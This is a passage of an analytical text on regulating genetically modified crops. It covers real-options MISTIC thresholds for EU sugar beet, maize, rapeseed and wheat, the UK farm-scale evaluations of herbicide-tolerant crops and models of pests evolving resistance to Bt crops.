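I* = R + W/[β/(β − 1)].

Later papers call I* the MISTIC, for maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible costs. For the EU as a whole, with present values converted to equal yearly amounts, the reversible benefit averages €199 per hectare of modified beet, the irreversible benefit is €1.59, and the hurdle rate is 1.67. Dividing 199 by 1.67 gives about 119, and adding 1.59 gives a MISTIC of €121 per hectare a year. An ordinary comparison of benefits and costs would set the limit at about €201, and the option to wait accounts for the €80 difference.

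### The results for sugar beet

Demont and colleagues estimated W by simulating the sugar market. The EU fixed its domestic sugar prices at the time, so consumers gained nothing in the simulation, and all the benefit went to growers. The estimate leaves out the seed companies' profits. Growers in the simulation adopted the beet half as fast as American farmers had adopted herbicide-tolerant soybeans, until it covered 75 per cent of beet land. Demont and colleagues estimated the growth and volatility of W from growers' gross margins (revenue minus variable costs) from 1973 to 1995.

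The hurdle rates range from 1.25 in France to 1.82 in Italy in the regions best suited to beet, and from 2.10 in Spain to 3.69 in Finland elsewhere. The MISTIC ranges from €50 per hectare a year in Ireland and Sweden to €212 in Portugal, though Portugal's figure uses the EU's average hurdle rate because data on margins were unavailable. Because Finland's hurdle rate is much higher than France's, its MISTIC is lower (€69 against €145), even though Finnish growers would gain more per hectare (€251 against €179).

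Keeping herbicide-tolerant sugar beet out of the EU cost growers about €169 million a year in lost benefits. The maximum tolerable irreversible cost (MISTIC) of €121 per hectare comes to €103 million a year, or €0.69 per household. Demont and colleagues put this at about €1 and concluded that the moratorium was right if the average household valued the irreversible costs at that much or more.

The round figure of one euro per household covers two different results. A hurdle rate calculated from EU-wide margins is only 1.04, because a bad year in one country offsets a good year in another, and it gives a MISTIC of €192 per hectare, or €1.10 per household. Averaging the national rates, weighted by beet area, gives 1.67. Demont and colleagues think this rate is more realistic because EU decisions depend on the votes of separate governments. It puts the limit nearer 70 cents than a euro per household.

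They also drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers. In 2003 they doubted that an average household would accept the loss of biodiversity for less than €1, which favours the moratorium. In the later chapter, Demont and colleagues doubted that the environmental cost would reach €121 per hectare, which favours release. They doubted it because the MISTIC is 76 times the irreversible benefit, and they found it hard to believe that the beet could do 76 times as much environmental damage as it prevents.

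That comparison is weaker than it looks. The irreversible benefit is small partly because they valued avoided pesticide damage at only €0.69 per kilogram of active ingredient, which they call a conservative figure. The benefit also includes only the gains from using less pesticide and diesel. A gene that escapes into weedy beet does a different kind of damage, and the size of that damage need not be related to the pesticide savings.

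### Maize, rapeseed and wheat

Other studies applied the method to more crops. *The Maximum Incremental Social Tolerable Irreversible Costs (MISTICs)* (Wesseler, Scatasta and Nillesen, 2007) covered herbicide-tolerant maize and Bt maize, which makes its own insecticide with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and the Adoption of Transgenic Crops* (Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont, 2006) compared both with the herbicide-tolerant beet. For Germany, Wree and Sauer studied rapeseed in *Genetically Modified Herbicide Resistant Rapeseed in Germany* (2016) and, in *High-Yielding Genetically Modified Wheat in Germany*, an experimental wheat that had yielded 28 per cent more grain than its parent variety in small glasshouse plots.

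| Crop | Hurdle rate | MISTIC per hectare | MISTIC per household or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant sugar beet, EU (Demont and colleagues) | 1.67 | €121 a year | €0.69 per household a year |
| Bt maize, EU countries (Wesseler and colleagues; Scatasta and colleagues) | Differs by country | €157 to €269 a year | €0.27 per household a year |
| Herbicide-tolerant maize, EU countries (Wesseler and colleagues; Scatasta and colleagues) | Differs by country | €15 to €135 a year | €0.46 per household a year |
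| Herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, Germany (Wree and Sauer) | 1.58 | €977, once | €13.80 per person, once |
| High-yield wheat, Germany (Wree and Sauer) | 1.03 to 1.43 | €205 to €338, once | €7.75 to €12.78 per person, once |

The German figures look much larger only because each is a single sum covering all future years. At the studies' discount rates, they equal about €1.13 per person a year for rapeseed (8.19 per cent) and between €1.36 and €2.25 for wheat (17.6 per cent). They also depend heavily on the assumed yields. Without the assumed 10 per cent yield gain, the rapeseed figure falls from €13.80 to €7.28. With a wheat yield gain of 10 per cent instead of 28, the highest wheat figure falls from €12.78 to €2.35.

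In every study the MISTIC is tiny per citizen and large per farm, because the gains come from one crop that few people grow. For sugar beet, €103 million a year comes to €0.69 per household across roughly 150 million households, but €369 per grower across roughly 280,000 growers. Wesseler and colleagues call this the decision makers' dilemma. They see good reasons to release the maize at once when they consider the national economy and farms, but good reasons to wait when they consider citizens, since a very small worry per person would outweigh the gains.

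The dilemma is about who gains and who loses. The two figures are equivalent as a test of whether total benefits exceed total costs, because a loss of more than €0.69 for the average household is a loss of more than €103 million for the EU. The household figure is easier to use, since surveys can ask people what they would pay to avoid modified crops. But a survey may not measure what people would pay to avoid a particular crop. To support their view that people would pay more than €1 a year over maize, Wesseler and colleagues cite a survey about vegetable oil and salmon. Someone who would pay €1 to avoid all modified food would not necessarily pay €1 for each crop. Scatasta and colleagues put the MISTIC for beet and both kinds of maize together at €1.83 per household, compared with lost benefits of €309 million a year. Wree and Sauer agree that a general assessment should add up all the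 possible crops.

### What the regulator learns by waiting

In these studies, the value of waiting comes entirely from uncertainty about farm income. Finland's hurdle rate of 3.69 reflects how beet growers' margins there moved between 1973 and 1995. It does not depend on whether beet has wild relatives in Finland or how many birds feed in the beet fields there. A regulator who follows the rule and waits is learning purely by waiting, and only about margins. The five governments that suspended approvals in 1999 had instead asked for better assessment and monitoring of risks.

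Demont and colleagues model the irreversible cost as known and constant, though they acknowledge that it is highly uncertain. They solve for I* partly to make that uncertainty matter less, which helps because they no longer need to put a figure on the harm. But the regulator still has to judge whether the harm is above or below €121, and the rule does not include the value of waiting until that judgement is better informed.

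A crop can pass the MISTIC test even when immediate release is worth less than waiting for a study or running a small trial, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the beet brings a steady €200 per hectare a year but has a one-in-five chance of causing lasting harm that costs €500 per hectare a year. The expected harm is €100, which is below the limit of €121, so the beet passes and would be released under the rule. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, immediate release is worth €1,000 per hectare. If a one-year study could establish whether the harm is real, waiting for the result would be worth about €1,455 per hectare. If only growing the beet could reveal the harm, but one per cent of the land were enough, a trial would be worth about €1,450 per hectare of all beet land, even if any harm on the trial land were permanent.

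The regulator in the model cannot choose such a trial and must either approve the crop for the whole market or wait. Release is still gradual, because farmers take time to adopt the crop. Demont and colleagues use an adoption curve in which it covers less than 5 per cent of beet land at the start and takes more than six years to reach half its maximum share. A real regulator would watch the first fields and could stop the crop from spreading to others, but the model includes no monitoring for harm during those years and no change of plan in response to a warning.

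Leaving out trials would matter less if trials revealed little. Demont and colleagues report that most of the gene-flow studies they reviewed suggest field trials cannot predict what will happen once farmers grow the crop outside controlled conditions. In Gans's model, less informative trials bring the best decision closer to all or nothing, which are the only choices here. But the same finding also undermines the case for waiting, because if neither small trials nor the passage of time can reveal the harm, a delay mostly provides information about sugar prices. The obvious remedy is a larger trial on ordinarily managed farms, but the model cannot be used to value one.

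Wesseler and colleagues took the yield and cost advantages of Bt maize from a 2004 field trial at Narbons in France and applied them to five countries. Their analysis therefore relies on trial results for farmers' gains, but treats environmental losses as an unknown to solve for.

### The choice of random process

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that benefits follow geometric Brownian motion. The main alternative is a mean-reverting process, in which the benefit tends to return to a normal level after a shock. Good and bad years then have less effect on long-run benefits, so the regulator learns less by waiting and the threshold for release is lower.

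Wesseler (2002), in *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops*, compared the two processes using data on French rapeseed from 1970 to 1995. He set the net irreversible cost, I − R, at 1 for simplicity, and the benefit at 1.32 because Canadian results suggested that herbicide-tolerant rapeseed would bring a gain of about 32 per cent. This benefit exceeds the threshold of 1.296 under a mean-reverting process but is well below the threshold of 2.43 under geometric Brownian motion. The example is weak evidence on whether the EU should have approved rapeseed, because the cost was chosen for convenience, but it shows that two common assumptions about the same data can lead to opposite conclusions.

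The Brownian threshold of 2.429 is puzzling. When the net irreversible cost is 1, the threshold should equal the hurdle rate, β/(β − 1), but the same table lists β as 1.453 and β/(β − 1) as 3.207. The standard formula also gives 3.207 with the growth rate, volatility and interest rates in that table. Wesseler doesn't explain where 2.429 comes from. The benefit of 1.32 is below both numbers, so his verdict stands, but the gap between the two processes' results may be even larger than he reports. If these thresholds applied to the average beet benefit of €199, the MISTIC would be about €155 per hectare with mean reversion, €83 with a hurdle rate of 2.43 and €64 with one of 3.207.

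More data may not settle which process is right. Wesseler notes that whether statistical tests accept or reject Brownian-type behaviour depends on the period the analyst chooses. Economists therefore advise choosing on theoretical grounds, but here the theory is biological and in dispute. If pests or weeds adapt to the crop, its advantage should shrink over time, which he models as mean reversion. Otherwise, it may keep growing. He combines the two processes and gets a threshold of 1.308, which the rapeseed only just passes.

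Demont and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote to their beet study. They accept that there is a case for mean reversion, and that geometric Brownian motion, which they used, leads to lower tolerable costs. Their choice therefore makes the test harder to pass. This caution is defensible, but it comes from an assumption about farm income. A regulator who wants to be cautious about the environment might prefer to say so openly and set a margin for it.

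### What a threshold is good for

The best argument for the MISTIC is that the alternatives are worse when nobody can estimate the harm. Wree and Sauer consider it unfeasible to quantify the irreversible costs of modified rapeseed with current knowledge. A conventional analysis would then have to omit those costs, which treats them as zero, or make up a number. The MISTIC calculation starts from farm benefits, for which data exist. Ecologists and citizens then only have to judge whether the lasting harm of the beet is likely to exceed €121 per hectare a year. A rough judgement is enough if all plausible harms are far below that limit or one is far above it.

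The MISTIC is less useful for inferring a government's motives. Wree and Sauer infer from the absence of modified wheat in Germany that society must value the potential irreversible costs above the MISTIC, but their rapeseed paper suggests a simpler explanation. In 2012 German farmers gained access to Clearfield rapeseed, a conventionally bred variety that tolerates a herbicide and behaves in the field much like the modified kind. If the objection to modified rapeseed were only about its effects on fields, the conventional variety should have faced the same objection. Wree and Sauer conclude that the EU's opposition has more to do with breeding methods and politics.

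Demont and colleagues argue that a harm can be biologically reversible and still leave a cost that nobody recovers. This is their reply to another common objection, that many of the feared effects are reversible. Insects that become resistant to Bt maize, for instance, may become susceptible again some years after farmers stop growing it. In their example, Bt maize brings a benefit of €200 in the first year and then either €300 or €100 a year for three years. Resistance eliminates the benefit for the next three years. Then the insects become susceptible again, and the maize brings €200 every year from then on. The episode also causes extra costs of €1,600.

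Growing the maize at once is worth €60 on average. Waiting a year, and growing it only if the yearly benefit turns out to be €300, is worth €171. The insects have fully recovered in either case, but the €1,600 is gone. The value of the option to wait depends on whether money or welfare is lost for good, and a costly recovery can be enough to cause such a loss. But if a crop's lasting benefits exceed its lasting costs, there is no net irreversible loss for delay to prevent, and therefore no case for waiting.

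### What the EU decided later

The EU introduced labelling and tracing, along with rules for growing modified and ordinary crops side by side. Wesseler and colleagues regard these measures as compensation for citizens who were worried about the crops, and for that reason call the postponement wise, though expensive. They estimate that Spain gained around €135 million from growing Bt maize for about five years, while France gave up around €310 million over the same period.

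Governments still disagreed under the new rules. In June 2005 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked ministers to end the bans and restrictions that Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg had imposed on eight authorised products. Ministers voted against all eight proposals (Times Higher Education, *GMOs*, 2005). The EU later passed an opt-out clause that lets a member country forbid its farmers to grow a modified crop the EU has approved, which is why Wree and Sauer analysed Germany alone. When they wrote, the EU had approved six herbicide-tolerant rapeseeds for import and processing as food and feed, but none for cultivation.

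The latest change concerns new genomic techniques, which alter a plant's DNA at chosen places or insert genes from plants that breeders could cross with it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the older law on modified organisms covered plants made with such techniques. Parliament and Council adopted separate rules in June 2026, in the European Union's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). These exempt plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, called category 1, from the older law. The rest are category 2 and remain subject to it. Member countries may restrict or prohibit growing category 2 plants, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026), a report from ISAAA, which promotes modified crops.

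Herbicide-tolerant plants cannot enter category 1, however small the change to their DNA. According to the regulation's preamble, growing them under the wrong conditions can produce resistant weeds or increase herbicide use, "regardless of the breeding technique". Herbicide-tolerant plants therefore still need authorisation, tracing and monitoring. Plants that make a known insecticide are also excluded from category 1, because they may harm pollinators and other useful insects. The new rules do not cover the modified beet and maize in the real-options studies, because these carry genes from bacteria, which no breeder could cross with a plant. The older law still applies to them in full.

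The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then, all plants made with the new techniques remain under the older law. The Commission still has to specify what evidence developers must supply to show that a plant belongs in category 1, and how they apply for authorisation in category 2.

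## The United Kingdom's farm-scale trials of herbicide-tolerant crops

In 1998 English Nature, the British government's adviser on wildlife in England, warned ministers that herbicide-tolerant crops might harm farmland plants and animals. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, later told Parliament that the government had decided to test this on ordinary farms before anyone grew the crops commercially (Hansard, 2004). The Farm Scale Evaluations covered beet, maize, and spring- and autumn-sown oilseed rape. Farmers sowed the first fields in 2000, and researchers published the main results in 2003 and 2005.

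### Why the trials needed working farms

British farmland had been losing weeds, and the animals that depend on them, for decades. Farmers had switched from spring-sown to autumn-sown cereals and had a wider choice of weedkillers, which killed more kinds of plant. Squire, one of the trials' scientists, explains in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* why genetically modified herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) crops worried conservationists. Broad-leaved weeds had their last good chance to set seed in the "break" crops that farmers grow between cereals, mostly oilseed rape. If farmers could clear those fields too, insects and seed-eating birds would have even less to eat.

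Small-plot trials in Britain and abroad had already suggested that the modified plants themselves had little or no ecological effect. Any harm would come from the spraying they made possible. A farmer can spray glyphosate or glufosinate over a tolerant crop well into the season and kill large weeds that other products miss. How many weeds survive depends on when and how often the farmer sprays, the weather, and the seeds already in the soil. The size of the harm also depends on what the same farmer would have sprayed on an ordinary crop, which researchers could learn only on working farms. *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* therefore describes the project as a study of crop management rather than of genetic modification.

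### Splitting the fields

Three public research institutes began work in April 1999 and spent the first year on the design. They decided to split each field in two, with the modified crop on a randomly chosen half. The farmer followed the industry's guidelines on that half and his normal practice on the other. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and history, so most of the variation between farms did not affect the comparison.

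SCIMAC, an industry body, drew up a list of fields, and the organisers chose from it to represent the range of British soils, climates and farming practices. According to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data, the trials covered 266 fields: 68 of maize, 67 of spring rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter rape.

In each half-field, researchers walked as many as 12 lines that ran 32 metres in from the edge. They counted seedlings and grown weeds, weighed the weeds, and measured the "seed rain", the seed that weeds shed. They sampled the seedbank, the store of living seed in the soil, before sowing and in the two following years. They also counted beetles, bees, butterflies, slugs and other invertebrates, partly with a suction sampler held over the weeds and soil for ten seconds at a time.

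Perry, Rothery and colleagues calculated in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations* (2003) that about 60 fields per crop, spread over three years, would be enough to give useful answers. The trials of spring-sown crops ended up with more than three times the replication of any of 82 comparable earlier experiments.

Confidence limits published later in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (Firbank, Rothery and colleagues, 2006) give a rough idea of how small a difference the trials could detect. A true fall of 20 per cent in the beet seedbank after one year had about a four-in-five chance of being detected as statistically significant. For the same chance of detection, the fall would have had to be about 25 per cent in maize, or around 60 per cent in beet if the trials had used six beet fields instead of about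 60.

The modified halves were no larger than 10 hectares each, so together they covered at most 2,660 hectares, a tiny share of British farmland. But detecting an effect that happens inside a field depends far more on the number of fields tested than on the share of the country they cover. Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of land on which the technology is released. Under that assumption, the trials would almost certainly have found nothing.

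### What happened to the weeds and insects

The main results for the spring-sown crops come from *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003), and those for winter rape come from *Effects on weed and invertebrate abundance and diversity of herbicide management* (Bohan and colleagues, 2005). The table shows results for the modified half of each field relative to the conventional half. Its seedbank figures for the spring-sown crops come from Firbank and colleagues.

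| Crop | Weight of weeds late in the season | Weed seed shed | Seedbank after one year | Seedbank after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | One-sixth to one-third | One-sixth to one-third | 21% lower | 5% lower (not significant) |
| Spring rape | One-sixth to one-third | One-sixth to one-third | 22% lower | 20% lower |
| Maize | 82% higher | 87% higher | 23% higher | 33% higher |
| Winter rape, broad-leaved weeds | One-third | One-third | Lower | Lower |
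| Winter rape, grass weeds | Three times | Almost five times | Higher | Higher |

Weed counts taken only early in the season would have led to the opposite conclusion about beet. Farmers spray conventional beet around sowing time, and soon afterwards it had only about a fifth as many weeds as the modified beet, which they had not yet sprayed. The first spray of glyphosate or glufosinate on the modified crop reversed the difference. Squire explains that the conventional treatments kill the first weeds but miss later ones, which grow under the crop's leaves and still shed seed. The later sprays on the modified crop killed these as well. In maize, the conventional weedkillers were so effective that the modified half had more weeds all season.

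Part of the seedbank gap in beet and maize existed before sowing. The modified halves started with 11 per cent less weed seed in the beet fields and 11 per cent more in the maize fields. Both differences could be due to chance, but the crops' effect on the seedbank was probably smaller than the gap in the table. The halves of the spring rape fields started almost level, so the evidence for that crop is better.

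The numbers of many animals rose and fell with those of the weeds. In *Invertebrate responses to the management of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant and conventional spring crops*, Brooks, Bohan and colleagues (2003) found fewer seed-eating ground beetles in modified beet and spring rape, and more in modified maize. In a companion paper, Haughton, Champion and colleagues (2003) reported fewer butterflies in modified beet and spring rape and fewer bees in modified beet, though most of the broad groups studied showed no difference. Springtails, which feed on decaying matter, were more common in all the modified crops, presumably because late spraying left more dead weeds.

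In winter rape, the total number of weeds hardly differed between the modified and conventional halves of the fields, because extra grasses made up for the missing broad-leaved plants. Counting only total weeds would have shown almost no effect. But insects and birds cannot simply switch from one kind of weed to the other. In July the modified halves had half as many bees and two-thirds as many butterflies as the conventional ones, according to Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap*. Chickweed and other broad-leaved plants are also an important food for skylarks, bullfinches and tree sparrows.

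These effects seem small compared with the differences between crops. Hawes and colleagues (2003), in *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes*, found that the numbers in some groups of invertebrates differed up to tenfold between crop species. Beckett told Parliament that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional. Farmers can switch from the best to the worst without permission, and nobody ran a comparable trial before they switched from sowing cereals in spring to sowing them in autumn.

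### The atrazine objection

In about three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had treated the conventional half with atrazine, an unusually harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw, so the modified maize might have looked good only by comparison. On 5 March 2004 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison unsatisfactory and invalid, and wanted no commercial planting until researchers had tested the maize again (BioCentury, *U.K. releases anti-GMO report*, 2004).

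Joe Perry, one of the trials' statisticians, and his colleagues had meanwhile re-examined the results from the fields where farmers had used herbicides other than atrazine. The Independent reported that modified maize in those fields had about 1.5 times as much wildlife as conventional maize. This advantage was about a third smaller than the original one.

This answer is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the original experiment's. The experiment randomly assigned the crops to the two halves of each field, but farmers chose whether to use atrazine, so the fields without it may have differed in other ways. Only four fields in the analysis had received no weedkiller from atrazine's chemical family. Perry's team also had to forecast what farmers would use after the ban. A new trial would have given better evidence, but only once farmers had chosen their replacements for atrazine.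 This difficulty affects any staged release that compares a new technology with an old one, because the old one can change before the decision takes effect.

### What the trials could not show

Each field grew the modified crop for only one season. The nearest thing to long-term evidence is Firbank and colleagues' seedbank figures for the second year. The effect lasted in spring rape and maize but mostly faded in beet, for reasons the researchers could not determine. They expect the differences in rape and maize to grow each time the crop is grown again. If every rape crop cut the seedbank by a fifth and nothing made up the loss in between, three crops would roughly halve it. But weeds may set more seed when they have fewer neighbours, which would slow the decline.

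A short trial can also make a crop look better than it is. In *Amelioration of biodiversity impacts of genetically modified crops*, Freckleton, Stephens and colleagues examined whether later spraying would help wildlife by leaving weeds in the field through the spring. Their population model suggests that most weeds would still die before setting seed, so any benefit in the first year or two would probably not last. A single season also could not show whether weeds would evolve resistance. Opposition politicians told Parliament that weeds had done so in North America and that farmers there had then sprayed more.

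Concern about birds was a main reason for the trials, but the researchers did not count them, and half a field is too small an area to show much about them. Haughton and colleagues similarly argue that finding fewer bees and butterflies in one half of a field may mean only that they preferred the other half, and that their populations would suffer only if food became scarce over a large area. The government's advisers therefore had to infer the harm to birds from the loss of weeds that the trials had found. The inference is plausible, but the trials did not test whether losing weeds reduces bird numbers.

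The project did not cover gene flow, but researchers used its fields to study it separately. Squire's institute measured how far oilseed rape pollen travels and found no distance at which cross-pollination stopped, even at several kilometres.

The results also apply only to the way farmers sprayed in the trials. *Management of genetically modified herbicide tolerant sugar beet* reports that, in later experiments, spraying early or only in bands generally left more weed seed in the soil than conventional treatment did, without reducing yields. Modified beet could therefore be better for birds than ordinary beet. But the usual two sprays over the whole field produced some of the highest yields, and farmers gain nothing from weeds. Squire expected most farmers to take the cheap and effective option, as they had with earlier weedkillers. A regulator who wanted the benefit would have to write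 the spraying method into the permit and check that farmers followed it.

### Protests and damaged fields

Some opponents thought the trials themselves were harmful. In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace activists attacked a field of modified maize at Lyng in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them the following year. The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* explains that the law allows people to damage property to protect other property, and the jurors accepted that the activists were trying to keep the maize pollen away from neighbouring crops.

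Times Higher Education counted 52 reported incidents against the programme. According to edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials*, the organisers had expected this and planned spare sites. Squire says that the damage destroyed very little data, although some farmers or their property were attacked. The large number of fields, which the statisticians wanted for other reasons, helped protect the trials from sabotage. Smaller experiments were easier to ruin. The charity Sense About Science surveyed attacks on basic research and found that researchers lost the work in 90 per cent of cases.

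### The decisions of 2004

The government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment gave its advice in January 2004 (reprinted in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results*, 2004). It concluded that, if farmers managed the crops as in the trials, modified beet and spring rape would harm weeds and probably the animals that depend on them, while modified maize would do no more harm than conventional maize. The committee added that conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant crops would probably have given similar results.

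On 9 March Beckett announced that the United Kingdom would oppose growing the beet and rape anywhere in the EU using the management tested in the trials. It would accept the maize on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in some other way that did no environmental harm. The companies holding the permit would have to monitor weedkiller use on conventional maize as atrazine went out of use, and supply new evidence if they wanted to renew the permit after October 2006.

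The Environmental Audit Committee had reported four days earlier, and complained that the government had not considered its objections in depth. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the committee's criticisms misleading and asked it to withdraw them, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004). The committee had also complained that the trials did not measure yields properly and compared the new crops only with conventional farming. The trials aimed only to find out what would change if farmers replaced their usual crop with the new one. The second complaint would be fair if they had aimed to find the best way to farm.

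The maize passed the trials but was never grown commercially in Britain. Its developer, Bayer CropScience, dropped the variety, Chardon LL, on 31 March, saying that the government's constraints made it "economically non viable" (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)). The modified beet and rape, which had failed the trials, did not become commercial crops in Britain either.

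### What the trials cost and left behind

The ecological studies cost the government £5.9 million for all four crops, according to Hansard (2003), or about £22,000 per field. The companies paid to supply, manage and dispose of the crops, and the government did not know how much they spent. Almost five years passed between the start of work and the decision on the spring-sown crops. The EU's moratorium would have held up beet and rape for much of that time anyway. The maize already had EU consent, so the trials did delay it.

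The trials clearly changed the government's advice. Several of the crops had passed most of the regulatory steps by the time the fields were sown, and tests on small plots had given little reason to stop them. Without evidence from whole fields, the advisory committee would have had a much weaker case against beet and rape. It is harder to say how much the trials changed what farmers grew, because most of the public disliked the crops and a government study had found that they offered British farmers only small benefits. Researchers had measured the loss of weeds, but nobody could say whether its cost was above or below the €121 per hectare a year that Demont and colleagues had calculated as tolerable for sugar beet.

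The trials comfortably met two of the conditions for useful staging, since they revealed a harm and did so before farmers had come to rely on the crops. The third condition is that a small release stays small. The trials met it for maize, which leaves no surviving plants in Britain, but not entirely for rape. Rape sheds seed that can lie in the soil for years, and wild-growing populations can last more than a decade on roadsides and disturbed ground.

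Some releases were also unplanned. Some of the conventional rape seed contained a little glyphosate-tolerant seed, and routine tests found small amounts of seed with antibiotic resistance in the modified batches. Squire thought the ecological effects would be very minor, and he doubts that stray rape will ever become a "superweed".

The lasting burden fell mainly on the farmers who had lent their fields. In mid-2003 the environment department asked them not to sow oilseed rape on the trial sites, two years after some had grown the modified crop. The EU was considering a limit of 0.5 per cent for contamination from experimental plants, which would allow fewer than one stray plant in every two square metres of a new rape crop. Squire and his colleagues could not promise that the fields would meet it. He thought a farmer should doubt whether waiting five years would be long enough to meet even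 a looser limit of 1 per cent.

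## Insect-resistant crops and the evolution of resistant pests

One season per field was enough to count weeds in the British trials, but the main worry about Bt maize and Bt cotton was that insects would evolve resistance, which takes many generations. These crops make a bacterial protein, a Bt toxin, that kills certain caterpillars or beetle larvae when they eat the plant. The toxin does little or no harm to most other species, and farmers who rely on it can spray less insecticide. But a few insects in a large population may carry a version of a gene that protects them. Where nearly every plant makes the toxin, those few produce most of the next generation, and eventually the toxin stops working.

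In 1997, soon after the first Bt crops went on sale, biologists' models suggested that pests could evolve resistance in as few as three years, according to a talk by the University of Arizona entomologist Tabashnik (2025), *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops*. A small field trial could not have tested the prediction, because insects fly in and out of a trial plot, and those that grew up on ordinary plants nearby far outnumber the few that survive in it. Laboratory work was more useful, because researchers bred resistant strains of some pests in containment. This showed that resistance was possible, but not how soon it would appear on farms.

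*An Economic Model of a Genetic Resistance Commons* (Noonan, 2003) treats the pests' susceptibility to the toxin as a common-pool resource, which many people draw on and nobody owns. A farmer who plants only Bt maize gets the whole benefit this year, while the resulting resistance spreads to everyone's fields. Resistance can also harm people who never bought the seed. Laxminarayan and Fischer (2004) point out that farmers, mostly organic ones, had sprayed Bt on their crops for more than four decades.

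### How a refuge delays resistance

The standard defence is to plant part of the crop without the toxin, as a refuge for susceptible insects. It works best when the rest of the crop produces a high dose of toxin. Suppose one gene controls resistance and the dose is high enough to make resistance recessive, so that only insects with two copies of the resistant version, or allele, survive. While the allele is rare, the few survivors on the Bt crop will mostly mate with susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring inherit only one copy, so the Bt crop kills them.

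Let p be the frequency of the resistant allele and f the share of the crop in the refuge. If insects mate at random, a share p² of the next generation has two copies and 2p(1 − p) has one. All the insects with two copies survive, and so does a share f of the others, namely those that hatch in the refuge. Counting the alleles among the survivors gives

next p = (p² + f·p(1 − p)) / (f + (1 − f)p²).

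With no refuge, the only survivors have two copies of the resistance allele, and the whole population is resistant after one generation. With a refuge, the allele's frequency, p, increases slowly at first. If p is 0.001, it rises by about 1.9 per cent a generation with a 5 per cent refuge, and by 0.4 per cent with a 20 per cent refuge. But the percentage increase is roughly proportional to p, so by the time p reaches 0.01, it is rising by about 19 per cent a generation with the 5 per cent refuge.

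| Generations with a 5% refuge | Frequency of the resistant allele | Insects that survive on the Bt crop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 50 | 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| 55 | 4% | 1 in 600 |
| 57 | 15% | 1 in 45 |
| 58 | 40% | 1 in 6 |
| 59 | 85% | 3 in 4 |

The resistance allele takes 50 generations to rise from a frequency of 0.1 to 1 per cent, but only nine more for most of the insects to become resistant. A pest with five generations a year, such as the pink bollworm in Arizona, would go through those nine generations in less than two years. With a 20 per cent refuge, the allele would take about 258 generations, or more than half a century, to pass 50 per cent.

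Monitoring therefore gives little warning. Someone who tested 1,000 larvae every generation would have about a two-in-five chance of finding even one resistant larva in the first 50 generations, and might dismiss it as a fluke. A genetic test would do better, since by then about one insect in 50 carries one copy of the allele, but researchers have to know which gene to look for.

The formula also shows why a small trial reveals nothing about resistance. If only a thousandth of the crop makes the toxin, the refuge is 99.9 per cent, and the frequency of a resistance allele that starts at 0.1 per cent grows by about one part in a million per generation. A small release does prevent the harm, though, and a refuge in effect permanently limits the scale of release.

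All this depends on the high dose. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, simulate a pest in which insects with one copy of the resistance allele survive on the Bt crop about 26 per cent as well as those with two. They took that figure from the cotton bollworm on an early Bt cotton. Using it in the one-gene example cuts the time for the allele's frequency to pass 50 per cent from 59 generations to five with a 5 per cent refuge, and from 258 to ten with a 20 per cent refuge. A regulator who wrongly assumes a high dose may therefore have a year or two before resistance spreads, instead of decades.

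### Resistance in an options model

Morel, Farrow, Wu and Casman (2003) analysed the regulation of Bt maize with the kind of real-options model that Demont and colleagues used for sugar beet. In an earlier version, as Wesseler describes it, the crop's net benefit varies randomly over time and resistance causes a sudden jump. The model treats gene drift, the movement of the new genes into other plants, as the irreversible cost and resistance as a loss of benefit.

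The model uses the same threshold rule as for the beet, but first subtracts an allowance for resistance from the benefits. In an example with invented numbers, the benefit is €200 per hectare a year, the discount rate is 10.5 per cent and the hurdle rate is 1.29. If resistance never develops, immediate release is justified as long as its irreversible cost is below about €1,480 per hectare. If resistance wipes out the benefit after five years on average, that limit falls to about €510. A refuge that lengthened the average to 20 years would raise the limit to about €1,000, before subtracting what the refuge costs farmers. The hurdle rate is the same in all three cases because resistance can start only after release.

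Both this model and Wesseler's assume that resistance is inevitable. Chris Gilligan, a plant scientist at Cambridge, objected that it may never occur, or may occur and then break down. Likewise, a gene that drifts into wild plants may spread for a while without persisting. He wanted economists to work out with biologists how sensitive their results were to such assumptions. His objections are fair. Temporary resistance would make the crop more valuable than the model implies, and a gene that failed to persist would reduce the irreversible cost, but a regulator would still not know how likely either outcome is.

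The jump in the options model is a reasonable description of what a farmer experiences, since the toxin works for years and then fails within a few seasons. But the model gives the jump the same chance of arriving each year however much Bt maize farmers plant. In the one-gene example, the date of failure depends almost entirely on the dose and the refuge. A regulator using the model decides whether to release the crop, but it may be more useful to decide how much land to keep free of it.

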